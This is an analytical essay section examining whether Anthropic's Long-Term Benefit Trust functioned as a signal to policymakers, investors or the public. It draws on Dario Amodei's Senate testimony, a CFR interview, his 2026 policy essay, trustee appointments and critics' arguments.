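In his prepared statement to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Dario Amodei introduced Anthropic as a public benefit corporation but did not mention the Trust. The hearing was a good opportunity to tell Congress about it, since Anthropic had created the Class T stock about two months earlier and Vox described the plan for the Trust in July.

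Amodei had another chance to describe the Trust when senators questioned him. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley asked him about Anthropic's structure and Google's stake in the company. Amodei answered that Google controlled no board seats, but he did not mention in that exchange that Anthropic was going to let people with no financial stake choose most of its directors. Hawley then argued that a company's idea of ethical conduct depends on who controls it, which is close to the problem that Anthropic designed the Trust to address.

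Amodei may have held back because Anthropic had not yet named the trustees. In his written statement, he cited Jason Matheny's Senate testimony on the dangers of AI and gave the Alignment Research Center as an example of a nonprofit trying to develop safety tests. Eight weeks later, Anthropic announced that Matheny and the Center's founder, Paul Christiano, were trustees. If the two men had already agreed to serve, the senators might have wanted to know about the connection.

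The September announcements also suggest that policymakers were not the Trust's main audience. Anthropic wrote that it hoped its scaling policy would inspire policymakers and other companies, but on the same day it declined to recommend the Trust as a model for anyone else.

In March 2025 Amodei had an even more direct invitation to use the Trust as a signal. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the council's president, Mike Froman, said that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples of how it affected Anthropic's products and strategy. Amodei gave four:

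- Anthropic had paid for years of research into the inner workings of AI models before it had any commercial value.
- It had trained its models to follow a set of written principles.
- It had delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure about safety.
- It had been the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy.

Amodei did not include the Trust in this answer. The delay was a better signal than the Trust because Anthropic had already made a sacrifice for it. He said the company had arguably given up the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. The Trust had so far elected one director and was not publicly known to have stopped anything.

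Amodei used the Trust to address policymakers in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that AI companies need more separation of power and accountability than most private firms, described the Trust as "one such structure", and said the industry should explore mechanisms that go further. This is a brief appeal for credit in a long essay. In the same essay, he asked for a law allowing the government to block dangerous models, so the essay does not support the suspicion that Anthropic created the Trust to avoid regulation. To show that the company was serious, he pointed to its legislative proposals and the money it intended to spend supporting them.

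Amodei thanked Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then the only trustees, for comments on drafts of the essay. He also thanked Matheny and Vas Narasimhan, a director the trustees had elected. All of them could offer useful advice, and their names may have made the essay more persuasive in Washington. But it is slightly awkward for trustees to help the chief executive make his case to the government when their job is to check him.

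### Trustees with government careers

The later trustees include a national security specialist, a former judge and a former central banker. Anthropic presented them as experts largely by listing their public offices. When it introduced Fontaine in 2025, it mentioned his work at the National Security Council, in the State Department, in Congress and on the Defense Policy Board. It said his experience would help the company deal with AI's growing effect on national security. In the same announcement, Amodei said that democracies should keep the lead in responsible AI development, a position he also urges on the US government.

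Anthropic's January 2026 announcement about Cuéllar also cited both his expertise and his positions, including his service on California's Supreme Court and leadership of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ben Bernanke was the easiest choice to justify that July, because he had studied banks and financial crises for years before leading the Federal Reserve through one, and had won a Nobel Prize for that research in 2022. Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called these qualities the standard for trustees.

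None of the three announcements cites a trustee's government contacts as a reason for the appointment. But a company would be unlikely to put that in a press release, and people who have held high office usually have both knowledge and contacts. Daniela Amodei came closest to admitting a second motive when she said at Stanford that Anthropic had chosen the first trustees for their "experience and interest and influence" in the public benefit sector. That sector is not the same as government, though, and she spoke before any of the three appointments.

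Cuéllar's move from the Trust to chief global affairs officer shows that Anthropic valued his skills in dealing with governments, but not that the trustees chose him for those skills. Existing trustees elect new ones after consulting the company, so Anthropic had more control over how it presented the appointments than over who was appointed.

Two early departures count against the idea that the Trust was mainly a way to gain influence in Washington. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A company seeking influence would have valued those connections most. But the trustees later shifted the Trust's membership towards people better known in government than in AI research.

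### The publicity criticism

Some critics think Anthropic's safety measures are mainly publicity. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She was discussing the scaling policy and Anthropic's general reputation, so her remark applies to the Trust only by extension.

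In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that by citing the Trust in his policy essay, Amodei helped turn Anthropic's reputation for safety into an asset that investors could price before a share offering. On this view, he was addressing policymakers but also had investors in mind. The timing fits, since the company went public five months later. But Yao and Guo also read the passage as a request for AI companies to have more room to take part in governance, when Amodei was asking for more checks on them.

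If Anthropic hoped its reputation would earn it gentler treatment, it was soon disappointed. Yao and Guo report that on 12 June 2026, the day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Anthropic had to disable them for everyone because it could not easily separate users by nationality. This is evidence about what the Trust achieved, not why Anthropic created it, because the company could have intended the Trust as a signal even if the signal failed.

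Some readers also thought publicity influenced the timing of the Trust's first appointment. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment in May 2024, within days of the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*. One commenter was about 75% confident that the company was trying to save face, but assumed the appointment had been under way for some time. Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post, thought the timing was more likely a coincidence or a response to questions inside Anthropic. Both were guessing, but if employees were asking such questions, they cared enough about the Trust to put pressure on the company.

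The Trust's timing is the main problem with the criticism that it was created for publicity. Anthropic put the committee that became the Trust into its Series A investment documents in 2021, about two years before Vox described the plan to the public. A company seeking publicity is unlikely to have kept the plan quiet for so long, especially while it was new and needed to attract staff. Anthropic is the source for this history, but the investors who signed those documents could contradict it if it were false.

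The committee could still have been a signal to some people, even at this early date. The first investors worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and the founders may have included the committee partly to convince them. The founders could also have told early recruits about it in private. The promise constrained them little at that stage, because the committee would not elect a director until 2023. The 2021 documents also don't show why Anthropic later publicised the Trust while keeping the trust agreement private. Doing so gave the company some of the benefits of a signal before most of its audience could check the terms.
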